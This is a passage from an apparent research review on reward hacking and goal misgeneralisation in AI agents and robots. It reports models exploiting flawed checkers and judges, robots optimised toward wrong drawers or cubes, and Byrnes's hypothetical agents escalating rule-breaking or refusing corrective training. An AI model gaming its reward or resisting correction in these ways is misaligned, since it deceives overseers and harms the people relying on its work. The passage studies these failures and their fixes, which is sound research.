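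If a recogniser makes random mistakes, with a false positive rate of ρ⁺ and a false negative rate of ρ⁻, a correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. When both rates are 20%, the difference is 0.6, and learning still goes in the right direction. In one study in the review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and one model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained on correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30%.

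A mistake that the agent can trigger may be far more damaging. Egashira and colleagues, whose experiments the review describes, made a checker accept any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the mistake. When the checker instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. The agent didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

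The damage in those experiments depended on the extra reward from the trigger multiplied by how often the model used it before training. Suppose one trick gains a robot 0.5 extra reward and already appears in 2% of its tries, for a product of 0.01. Another gains 0.9 but appears once in 10,000 tries, for a product of 0.00009. The robot is much more likely to learn the first trick, even though the second brings more reward each time.

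Checkers that researchers hadn't deliberately broken failed in similar ways. One language model used as a judge accepted generic openings, and after another model was trained against it, 94% of that model's responses were just "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But tests that passed some wrong computer programs did little harm over 800 steps, because the model didn't learn to produce more of those programs.

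These results partly support both sides. In one comparison, judges with at least 92% accuracy improved a model and judges with 81% or less made it worse, so accuracy matters. But accuracy on a fixed test doesn't measure how easy a mistake is to trigger. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used at least one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The rule for predicting exploits may therefore not apply directly to visual recognisers.

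### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would train agents of several strengths against recognisers of several accuracies, and keep training them well after the reward stops rising. It would also have to track real success throughout, using human judgements or direct measurements that don't contribute to the reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the recogniser's errors on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training, because the recogniser's accuracy can change as the agent changes.

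Before training begins, the researchers should also list the recogniser's mistakes that the untrained agent already triggers, and record how often it triggers each one and how many tasks each one works on. They could then predict which mistakes will spread during training. If agents mostly exploited mistakes from that list, designers could find and repair the important ones in advance. If stronger agents kept discovering new ones, the recogniser's good performance on ordinary examples would be much less reassuring.

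Repairing the recogniser between rounds of training would test whether its mistakes eventually run out. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers retrained a judge on strings that had fooled it. Its false positives during later training fell from an average of 655 to 42, and they stopped causing collapses. But a fresh search still found strings that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Many more rounds would show whether that rate approaches zero or levels off, and whether agents in training find the remaining strings without a dedicated search.

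## What happens when robots are rewarded by what a camera shows

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated hand to pick up a ball, using a reward learned from people's judgements of short videos. The hand only seemed to grasp the ball, but the camera angle misled the people judging the videos. Robots are a good test of category rewards because researchers can check the facts separately from the picture. In a simulator, they can look up where the ball is, and on a real robot, they can measure which drawer opened.

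### Reward without success

*From Demonstrations to Rewards*, published in mid-2026, describes the robot whose predicted reward rose although it never completed its task. A simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL received frames from the attempt so far and output 1 for a complete task or 0 for an incomplete one. The arm learned only from those outputs.

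To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers took three successful demonstrations and cut each into clips ending at every possible point. The model output 1 for 0.6% of the clips that ended with the nut on the peg and 5.3% of those that ended with it off. It therefore rewarded unfinished work at about nine times the rate of finished work, so training an arm on those outputs encouraged it to avoid finishing.

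The researchers' fix, Demo2Reward, rewrites the model's instruction and leaves the model itself unchanged. A second model gets the current instruction, a correctly labelled demonstration, the current error rates and five attempts that the first model misjudged. It then proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it scores better on the demonstration clips. This repeats 100 times. The researchers run the search ten times and settle on the best instruction before the robot starts to learn.

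The score for an instruction is

true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

so removing a single percentage point of false positives counts for as much as going from recognising no successes to recognising all of them. The weights are this uneven because a missed success only costs the robot a reward that it can earn on another try, whereas a false positive gives it something wrong to aim for. The drawback is that an instruction that always produces the answer 0 scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. A search that finds one rarely recovers, which is why the researchers run ten.

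| Task | Successes recognised, before → after | False positives, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place a can | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

The zeros in the last column come from the same clips that the search used to choose the instruction, so they don't show that false positives disappeared. But the robots did learn better with the new instruction. With the square nut, it recognised far fewer successes than the old one, yet the robot trained with it succeeded more often, which supports the decision to prioritise avoiding false positives.

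On four other simulated tasks, including the nut and the stick, the rewritten instructions raised success rates by up to 40%. Even robots trained on the simulator's own record of success peaked at only 60% to 80%. On one task, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, robots trained with the new instruction did nearly as well. RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model, whose rewards had worked well on a real arm, led to no meaningful success on any of the four tasks. In these experiments the model judged each attempt once, at the end, so the robot had fewer chances to collect a mistaken reward than in the original failure.

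The researchers also trained a real robot arm to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a reward based on the measured position of the robot's hand, to within a few centimetres. That measurement is a reasonable check while the hand is holding the lid, but it doesn't measure the position of the lid itself.

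Some of the new instructions describe the goal more exactly, such as requiring the nut to sit fully on the peg with no visible gap. Others add odd requirements. One counts the mug as in place only if a small green dot, presumably a marker drawn by the simulator, is visible near the spout. Two instructions for closing a box require the robot to have lifted the box off the table, which nobody had asked for. With only three demonstrations, anything that happens in all of them can look like part of the task, as we would expect from the counting argument. At least a designer can read these instructions and notice the mistake, which is much harder with a network's weights.

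Rewording an instruction can spoil a reward as well as repair it. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language reward models the same robot behaviour with differently worded descriptions of the same goal. The wording alone could substantially change the progress score, even from one indicating failure to one indicating success. An owner who asks for the bedroom to be "tidied" on Monday and "put in order" on Tuesday may therefore be training the robot towards two different categories.

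### The wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues trained a robot to open the middle drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a model trained to judge progress and success from video. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening a different drawer in 14.1%. After training, both rates had risen by 10 to 11 percentage points. Anyone tracking real success would notice the failure of the arm with the nut, but this one is easier to miss because the robot's success rate also rose. When the researchers instead based the reward on the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

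Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 53.9%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure was still high because only about 17% of the failures were of this kind, and Robometer got about 91% of the other comparisons right. In most of those other failures, the robot had hardly done anything.

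The formula for training with a penalty, with β as the penalty's strength, explains why both outcomes grew. If p is the share of attempts with a certain outcome, then under weak optimisation

d log p / d(1/β) = average reward for that outcome − average reward for all attempts

Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Subtracting the overall average gives a right-hand side of 0.32 for successes and 0.29 for wrong drawers, so both should become more common at nearly the same rate. Wrong-drawer failures can increase even though they score lower than successes, because they score higher than the robot's usual failures.

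Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions before training on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The robot was in effect choosing between two positions, so the relevant comparison was between stacking the decoy and stacking the target. The rule predicted trouble in one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

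The drawer result also held on a real robot arm. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of 120 trials to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10% after training on task completion. The success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20% with task completion.

Robometer's scores apparently reflect that a drawer has opened without properly reflecting which one. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, attempts that opened the middle one still scored higher. So a score can stay much the same when an instruction's meaning changes, although the results on paraphrases show that rewording alone can change the score.

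After each attempt, their repair uses the simulator to redraw the scene with every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, then gives the new pictures to the same Robometer. A wrongly opened drawer is back in its starting position, so opening it earns little. Wrong-drawer failures by the untrained robot score 0.19 on average with this reward, compared with 0.27 for all its attempts. With this reward, wrong-drawer failures on the real arm stayed at 10.8%. In the stacking task, the equivalent failures disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Cancelling the reward whenever an unnamed object moved didn't work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

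This is good evidence for the view that reward should track the actual state of the world. The recogniser was as fallible as before, but the designers used the true state of the scene to remove a misleading part of the picture. However, the method needs a simulator that contains every object, and nobody has one for an ordinary bedroom. Without a simulator, designers can run a check before training. They label a few hundred of the untrained robot's attempts by hand and see whether the recogniser scores a certain kind of failure above the attempts that failure could replace. The check was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, seven of them predicted in advance, but it only works for failures that somebody has thought to look for.

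### Four contrasts on real video

In a November 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues tested how common such errors are. They collected 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, filmed by up to three cameras. Annotators marked each moment when the robot met one of the task's conditions or undid it, so the researchers could compare an evaluator's score with the actual state of the task throughout the video. They picked out four situations in which the task's appearance differs from its actual state, and tested 27 evaluators.

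The table covers the 26 evaluators that could score a video from a single camera. It gives each evaluator's F1 score for detecting setbacks, the moments when the task moves further from completion. F1 combines the share of real setbacks that an evaluator detects with the share of its reported setbacks that are real, and a perfect score is 1.

| Contrast | Example | Best evaluator | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
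| Motion without effect | The robot makes a watering motion but the plant gets no water | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Wrong object or destination | It puts a product in the wrong basket | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Condition achieved, then lost | It shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Decisive view missing | A camera on its wrist faces the front of the drawer it is filling | 0.29 | 0.19 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came first in every row except the second, where a specialised evaluator called VLAC-Cut did best. The hardest setbacks to detect were the 54 in the videos that followed a placement in the wrong spot. General-purpose models detected 4% to 35% of these when they compared neighbouring frames, and 0% to 6% when they scored the whole video at once. Specialised evaluators did better, but none detected more than half. The general-purpose models were much better at detecting dropped objects.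 A drop looks like a setback, but a viewer has to check the instruction to see that putting an object neatly in the wrong basket isn't progress.

Setbacks, in which the robot lost progress it had already made, were easier to detect. One specialised evaluator detected 68% of them and Robometer 55%, but RoboReward's model detected none. These percentages are rough because all the setbacks came from seven attempts.

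Evaluators also differed a great deal in the final scores they gave failed attempts. Liang and colleagues took 34 failures from the first two contrasts and counted how many ended with a score at least as high as the median for successes at the same task. The share was 3% for the best evaluator, Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 72% for the worst. The choice of recogniser therefore matters a good deal, even among current ones.

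### Scores that follow the clock

Liang and colleagues concluded that moment-by-moment scores follow the course of an attempt more closely than the state of the task. In 131 attempts, the task either went backwards at some point or ended unfinished. Of the 27 evaluators, 17 gave scores that matched elapsed time better than the state of the task on most of these attempts. When the robot in the third example knocked the shelf over, true progress on the task dropped to zero. Scores from five of nine evaluators also dropped almost to zero, but scores from two ended higher than before the accident.

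The likely cause is the training data. In a successful demonstration, later moments are almost always closer to completion, so a model trained mostly on successes can do well by learning to estimate how much time has passed. A common test has the same flaw, because it measures whether scores rise steadily during a successful attempt. A program that outputs only the elapsed time, without using the video, gets a perfect 1.000 on it. RoboReward's model got 0.807, one of the higher results among specialised evaluators, yet it had the lowest setback score of that group, at 0.07. A robot rewarded moment by moment with such a score could collect a lot of reward by continuing to appear active, even without making progress.

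### When the camera misses it

In 402 of the 1,117 videos, the camera didn't show enough to judge the task fully. Chen had the same problem with 200 robot videos shared by hobbyists and researchers. In 65 of them, the person labelling the videos couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded. Ordinary camera positions are therefore enough to create the camera gap, without any deception by the robot.

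Liang and colleagues found that hiding the decisive view reduced accuracy for 24 of 26 evaluators. They also tested evaluators on 22 videos that showed none of the task. When asked to compare neighbouring frames, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress 55% to 99% of the time, and no evaluator signalled that it couldn't judge.

However, the researchers had told these models to answer either "closer" or "further", with no third option. When the same models scored a whole video and could leave the score unchanged, they mostly did. The forced-choice result therefore doesn't show that the models couldn't recognise a missing view if asked.

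How a recogniser handles missing evidence affects what a robot learns. In one attempt, a robot successfully put a bottle opener in a drawer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which couldn't see the opener go in. The low score is wrong, but it is the safer mistake in a reward because a robot gains nothing by hiding the result. Another evaluator gave a higher final score from the wrist camera than from the front camera, which would reward a robot for hiding the result.

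Extra cameras help. Five evaluators that take each camera's view as a separate input did better with a poor view plus two others than with one good view. With three views, GPT-6.1 Sol's setback score rose from 0.35 to 0.51 when it compared neighbouring frames. But these robots had not learned to hide anything from the cameras, so the gain might shrink during training.

### Careless and unsafe work

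A reward can be wrong even when the camera shows everything that matters. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, asked a two-armed robot to lift a lid and put it on a table without hitting a nearby bowl. The lid hit the bowl in plain view, but all three reward models they tested kept raising their scores. In another video, two of the models still raised their scores when a robot pouring nuts from a cup spilled some outside the plate.

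The models ranked pairs of real attempts at the same task the same way people did 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects. For using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, the figure was only 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. One of the three models relied on GPT-5, from 2025, so newer models may do better.

Tian and colleagues say models have little basis for marking careless work down because too few failures have been recorded. They don't think the cause is the camera's inability to register force or touch, since people can judge these attempts without that information too. That places the fault in the recogniser rather than the camera, so better training could fix it.

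Their own test partly supports this. Written descriptions of typical failures hardly helped the model based on GPT-5. Adding real examples of failures improved its agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, agreement improved by about 10% only when the examples also included a score for each moment. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the benefit may be smaller for unfamiliar tasks.

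### Is it enough to rank attempts?

A recogniser can be less accurate if a designer only uses it to rank or filter finished attempts, and Liang and colleagues measured how well current ones do this. The attempt that GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest on each task was the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 44% for an attempt chosen at random. Of the attempts that RoboReward's model ranked in the top tenth, 93% were fully complete, compared with 47% of all attempts. The same model missed nearly every setback, so a recogniser can rank finished attempts well even if it tracks attempts in progress poorly.

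However, completion is easier to rank than quality. Tian and colleagues' low figures for tool use also come from ranking, but against people's overall ratings of the work, which reflect safety and care as well as completion. A filter can also keep one particular kind of failure. Suppose a designer uses Robometer, which scores right and wrong drawers almost equally, to filter the untrained drawer robot's attempts. If the filter keeps right-drawer and wrong-drawer attempts at the same rate and discards everything else, the robot will open the wrong drawer in 45% of the remaining attempts.

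Luo and colleagues also tested something close to pure selection. They froze the robot's network and trained only a small program to choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, each of which makes the network behave somewhat differently. Wrong-object failures still increased in 11 of 20 training runs. In the two runs that optimised hardest against Robometer on the drawer task, success also fell.

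Ranking recordings can work with a worse recogniser than rewarding the robot directly, mainly because it usually gives the robot less opportunity to exploit the recogniser's mistakes. A designer who filters a set of recordings once and has someone check what remains takes little risk. But if the designer retrains the robot on those recordings, collects new attempts and filters again, the robot can still learn to exploit those mistakes, though more slowly than it would with a direct reward.

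## Which of several coinciding features does a learner pick up?

One rewritten instruction for the robot with the mug required a small green dot to be visible, presumably because the dot appeared in the successful demonstrations. The counting argument shows that a learner could pick up the wrong feature when two features always occur together in training. Experiments can show which one it picks up and how much extra information it takes to change that.

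*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in their chest to treat it. A classifier trained on these X-rays can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It then does worse on patients who haven't been treated yet, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

### A smile and a word

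In 2022, the company Aligned AI built a cleaner test called HappyFaces. Every labelled picture shows either a smiling face with the word HAPPY written across it or an unsmiling face with the word SAD. The classifier then receives an unsmiling face with the word HAPPY. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, which introduced the test, suggests that a typical network might answer "happy" because the word is more prominent than the expression. If that answer were used to reward a robot for making people happy, the robot could earn the reward by writing the word on people's faces, without making anyone happy. But "happy" would be the right answer if the designer had wanted a program that reads text, and the labelled pictures would have been the same.

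The task is therefore to learn two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. A program gets the labelled pictures and a set of unlabelled ones, in some of which the face and the word conflict. A program that learned only the words would get all the words and half the expressions right, an average of 75%, so only scores above that are meaningful. The task gets harder as conflicting pictures become rarer. The best score at the time was 92.5% when 10% of the unlabelled pictures conflicted, and the best average over conflict rates from 0% to 30% was 90.3%.

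Once the program has both classifiers, it can show a person one picture that they label differently and ask for the right label. The answer determines which classifier to use for all later pictures. Aligned AI's researchers call the general aim "concept extrapolation", which means safely extending a concept learned in training to new situations.

One reader thought that HappyFaces was a problem of sorting pictures into four groups, and that a system prepared for every way a concept could split would need more than two classifiers. Another asked what would stop people cropping the pictures and training on the face and the word separately. The organisers regarded this as cheating because it relies on a person knowing which features are involved. The first reader replied that a customer buying a safety product would want it to include such knowledge. That seems right when engineers know which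 features might coincide, but the method is most useful when nobody has noticed the coincidence.

### Learning several readings at once

Lee and colleagues developed a method of this kind. Their network has a shared body, which processes the picture, and two or more "heads", which each give an answer. Training minimises

(errors on labelled pictures) + λ₁ · (mutual information between heads) + λ₂ · (departure from the expected mix of answers)

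where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty, and the second and third terms use unlabelled pictures of the kind the network will meet later. Mutual information measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. If both heads answer "yes" half the time, it is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 bit when they always agree. It is also 1 bit when they always disagree. A simple reward for disagreement could produce a head and its mirror image, which both rely on the same feature, and the mutual information penalty prevents this.

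The formula also suggests why the method works best on HappyFaces when the expression and the word conflict in about half of the unlabelled pictures. If they conflict in only 10%, a correct expression classifier and a correct word classifier agree on the other 90%, so they share 0.53 bits of mutual information. The penalty on mutual information then pushes the two heads away from this correct pair of classifiers.

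After training, the method picks out the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels a few of them. If all the cows in training stood on grass and all the camels on sand, one labelled cow in a desert could be enough to choose between the heads. A person could also look at a map of the regions each head relies on and choose the head that responds to the animal.

In the main test, every water bird in the labelled pictures was on a water background and every land bird on a land background. Lee and colleagues then measured accuracy on the one of the four bird and background combinations that the classifier got wrong most often. Their method scored 82.4%. Two networks trained separately in the usual way scored 34.8%, and using extra labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%. Training a second network did not help, apparently because it also learned to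 rely on the background.

The results were weaker on a set of celebrity photographs in which the coincidence was strong but not perfect. The method scored 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for the best rival, when researchers could tune each method using labels for the misleading feature. Without those labels, the rival fell to 40.6% and the new method stayed at 55.0%. The method also needs unlabelled pictures in which the features don't coincide, such as cows in deserts. A designer without such pictures can't use it to discover that the learner could pick up more than one feature.

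By 2026, recognisers had learned from far more data, but coinciding features still caused trouble. Robometer gave almost the same scores for opening the right drawer and the wrong one, perhaps because a robot that opens a drawer in a recorded demonstration has nearly always opened the right one. *value generalisation 2 the missing hole in ais abilities*, a 2026 post, argues that language models are good at discussing how a concept applies but bad at noticing when they have the wrong description of a situation. Its example draws on the story that Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was given a story about someone who gripped a small pale fellow by the neck and argued that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model recognised the allusion and recommended using a chicken instead, but still took the fellow to be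 human.

A reader objected that the model was given only a few words, whereas anyone who was there would have seen a chicken. The author accepted that a good scene-describing program would solve this case, but expected such programs to fail in others. One informal trial is weak evidence either way. But the trial does show a weakness in any plan to ask a person about ambiguous cases, because the recogniser first has to detect the ambiguity.

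### A coin at the end of the level

An agent can pick up the wrong feature even if its reward is perfectly accurate. CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded them only for getting it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its designers didn't intend.

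Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels. But a program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%, so the agent probably ran into most of its coins by chance. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

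Each agent in the original study had a policy and a value function, and training with a correct reward gave the two parts different wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues found that the value function's estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and that adding or removing the coin made no noticeable difference. They then made the wall passable. If the policy had learned to reach the wall, the agent should have stopped there. Instead, it went through and kept moving right in all 114 attempts that got that far.

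In another of their tests, the agent had to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third test, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, and occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it had.

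Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom worked at Aligned AI, applied concept extrapolation to the coin. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward. Their algorithm compared what the agent saw there with the training levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two functions, with no human choice, got it in 65.4%. This suggests that a single choice by a person can help. However, the algorithm is proprietary, the paper reports results for only one game, and the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

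### How many exceptions it takes

Varying the training levels is a simpler remedy. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level could then find them anywhere. A maze required more variation. When the researchers placed a piece of cheese at random within one corner region, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

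Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how common the exceptions have to be in three similar games. They varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from the coinciding one, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

| Game | Intended goal | What coincides with it | Share of exceptions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
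| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reaching the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reaching the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collecting keys | About 10% |

They also explained why a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the most an agent can earn in a level is 1, and a share α of the levels are exceptions. An agent that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in all the other levels, so its average is at most α below the best possible. If α is 1%, the agent can have the wrong goal and still be within 0.01 of the best possible average. Training that stops improving at about that point may never correct the goal.

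To fix this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's actual score. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in the exceptions, so the training program shows it those levels more often. The researchers proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible can't have this kind of wrong goal. In practice, every regret-based method they tried solved the corner game when 1% of levels were exceptions. The best one, which could calculate the highest possible score in each level exactly, succeeded in all three games even with 1 exception in 100,000 levels.

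A version that isn't given the highest possible score has to estimate it from the agent's best result so far. In the game with keys and chests, the agent rarely scored well on the exceptions by chance, so the estimates were too low and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

A more serious obstacle for category rewards is that the proof assumes the reward is correct in the exceptions, which are unusual situations where a recogniser is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the recogniser judges a bedroom tidy whenever the clutter is under the bed. A robot that puts things away properly but doesn't finish will appear to have high regret in rooms with plenty of space under the bed, because a much higher score is available there. The training program would send it to more of those rooms, and might teach it sooner to push clutter under the bed.

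### Goals left over from earlier training

Many systems are trained in stages, and what they pick up in one stage can affect the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned a single target, such as a red cross, and others learned one target and then a second. The researchers then had each agent choose between the two objects in every possible pair from a set of 24, most of which had never been its target.

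The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores given to each object for each agent correctly predicted, in about 90% of held-out pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Features of the first target still attracted agents after the second stage, even if the second target didn't have them.

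Brown and Young explained this with a small model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the target's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. In the simplest version, every feature starts at 0 and is equally easy to learn, and the required increase is split equally between the target's colour and its shape. If the fixed level is 4, three courses of training lead to these values:

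| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, red is already worth 2 when the second stage begins, so only 2 more units are needed, and the diamond gets one of them. Black is worth 0, so this agent values a black cross at 2 and a black diamond at 1. Given a choice between the two, it would choose the cross about 73% of the time, although its most recent training was on diamonds. If shape is easier to learn than colour, shape gets a larger share of each increase.

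The full model has a total of 57 adjustable numbers for all the agents. After the researchers fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. That is encouraging for designers who want to predict what a system will pick up. However, the mazes were very simple, and a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well.

The preference for shape is also the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem, although both groups used the same learning algorithm to train image-processing networks in mazes. Which feature a network picks up evidently depends on details such as the particular shapes and colours, so a designer can't rely on a general rule.

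### Does the agent seek the reward?

The reward is one of the features that coincide in training. Whenever a robot successfully tidies a room, the room is tidy, the recogniser classifies it as tidy, and the robot receives the reward. The robot would have a reason to look for the recogniser's mistakes if it came to pursue the reward, but not if it came to pursue tidy rooms.

Turner, who doubted that a genome can reach learned concepts, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that agents will not usually make reward their main goal. Like Pope, he holds that reward strengthens the thinking that led to it. Someone who enjoys a slice of pizza was probably thinking beforehand that the shop was nearby or that it would be fun to see friends, so reward strengthens those thoughts. Hardly anyone was thinking about their brain's reward circuits. If a person presses a button to reward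 a robot for putting trash in a can, training strengthens the robot's ways of finding and moving trash. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has no habit of acting for the reward. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would change its habits in a way that left more trash on the floor.

In reply to the common objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argued that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the target is the only red object, agents that go to red objects get just as much reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but it produced people who care about many other things. He also pointed out that proofs that an agent will end up maximising reward assume it tries everything often enough. If these proofs applied to people, everyone would eventually travel across the world to take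 whatever drug was most rewarding.

The CoinRun agents fit this account, since they learned to move right rather than to seek coins or reward. But an agent can exploit a recogniser without seeking reward. The image generator that wrote "sixx ttutttas" over its turtles only had to produce writing occasionally for training to make it more common. Turner's argument suggests that an agent will exploit the recogniser's mistakes that it already encounters, which fits the experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review.

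Turner later limited the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without planning through a world-model, though he thought the main lessons would apply more widely. He also now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Language models already have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may have thoughts about it that training could strengthen.

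Byrnes, who has a different kind of agent in mind, puts more weight on over-sculpting, in which continued training fits the agent's desires to the reward function, including its errors. In an extreme example from *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an agent whose reward depends on human feedback might learn to get good feedback by kidnapping people's families. Such behavior can develop gradually. In *Reward Function Design*, an agent first breaks rules in small ways that nobody notices, and each success makes it more inclined to break rules, until it is ready to do something much worse.

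Byrnes accepts that an agent can resist this process. He gives the example of the many people who avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brain's reward function would rate taking the drug as good, but their value function rates the plan as bad, and they act on the value function. Some people also change the reward itself. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect.

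Turner and Byrnes agree that people can decline a reward they know is available. This foresight helps a designer only if the agent has already learned good values. A robot that had learned to value full laundry baskets might also refuse the training that would correct it. And foresight doesn't protect an agent that comes across the reward by accident, as someone might become addicted to a painkiller after an operation.

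In the experiments with exceptions, agents learned something other than the reward, as Turner expected. But when 1% to 10% of levels contradicted what they had learned, further training usually brought them into line with the reward, as Byrnes expected. This was an improvement because the reward in those games was correct. If a recogniser's mistakes made up a similar share of a robot's experience, the same process could teach the robot to exploit them. An agent trained with a flawed recogniser won't necessarily search for flaws, but it will probably learn to exploit a flaw it often encounters.

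### Do separate models learn the same concepts?

If different learners tended to form the same concepts, designers would have less reason to worry that a learner would interpret their examples in an unexpected way. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. To test this, they gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they found its nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the items represented most similarly, and counted how many the two models shared. More capable language models matched vision models better, but the best score was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong or weak agreement.

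Later work has both strengthened and weakened the case for convergence. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's vectors into another's without any examples of the same text in both, which would be very hard if the models organised meaning differently. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported that common measures of similarity rise with network size, even when the networks have no more in common. Once they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though the same items still tended to be close neighbours in different models.

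This supports to some extent both the natural abstraction hypothesis and Legg's expectation that a capable machine will have concepts close to ours. It has much less bearing on which of two coinciding features a recogniser or an agent will use, because researchers mostly measure similarity on ordinary pictures and text, where the features usually coincide. On the CoinRun training levels, a network that represented the coin and one that represented the end of the level would group the pictures in much the same way.

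Even learners with identical representations could pick up different features. In Lee and colleagues' method, both heads share one body, yet one head can classify by the bird and the other by the background. The last step, from the representation to the answer, is what matters for a reward, and the training examples can fail to determine that step however good the representation is.

Separate models may also pick up the same wrong feature. The two ordinary networks in the bird test both did badly on the unusual combinations, and Kelly and colleagues found that different vision-language models tend to fail on the same variants of a question. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the intended category.

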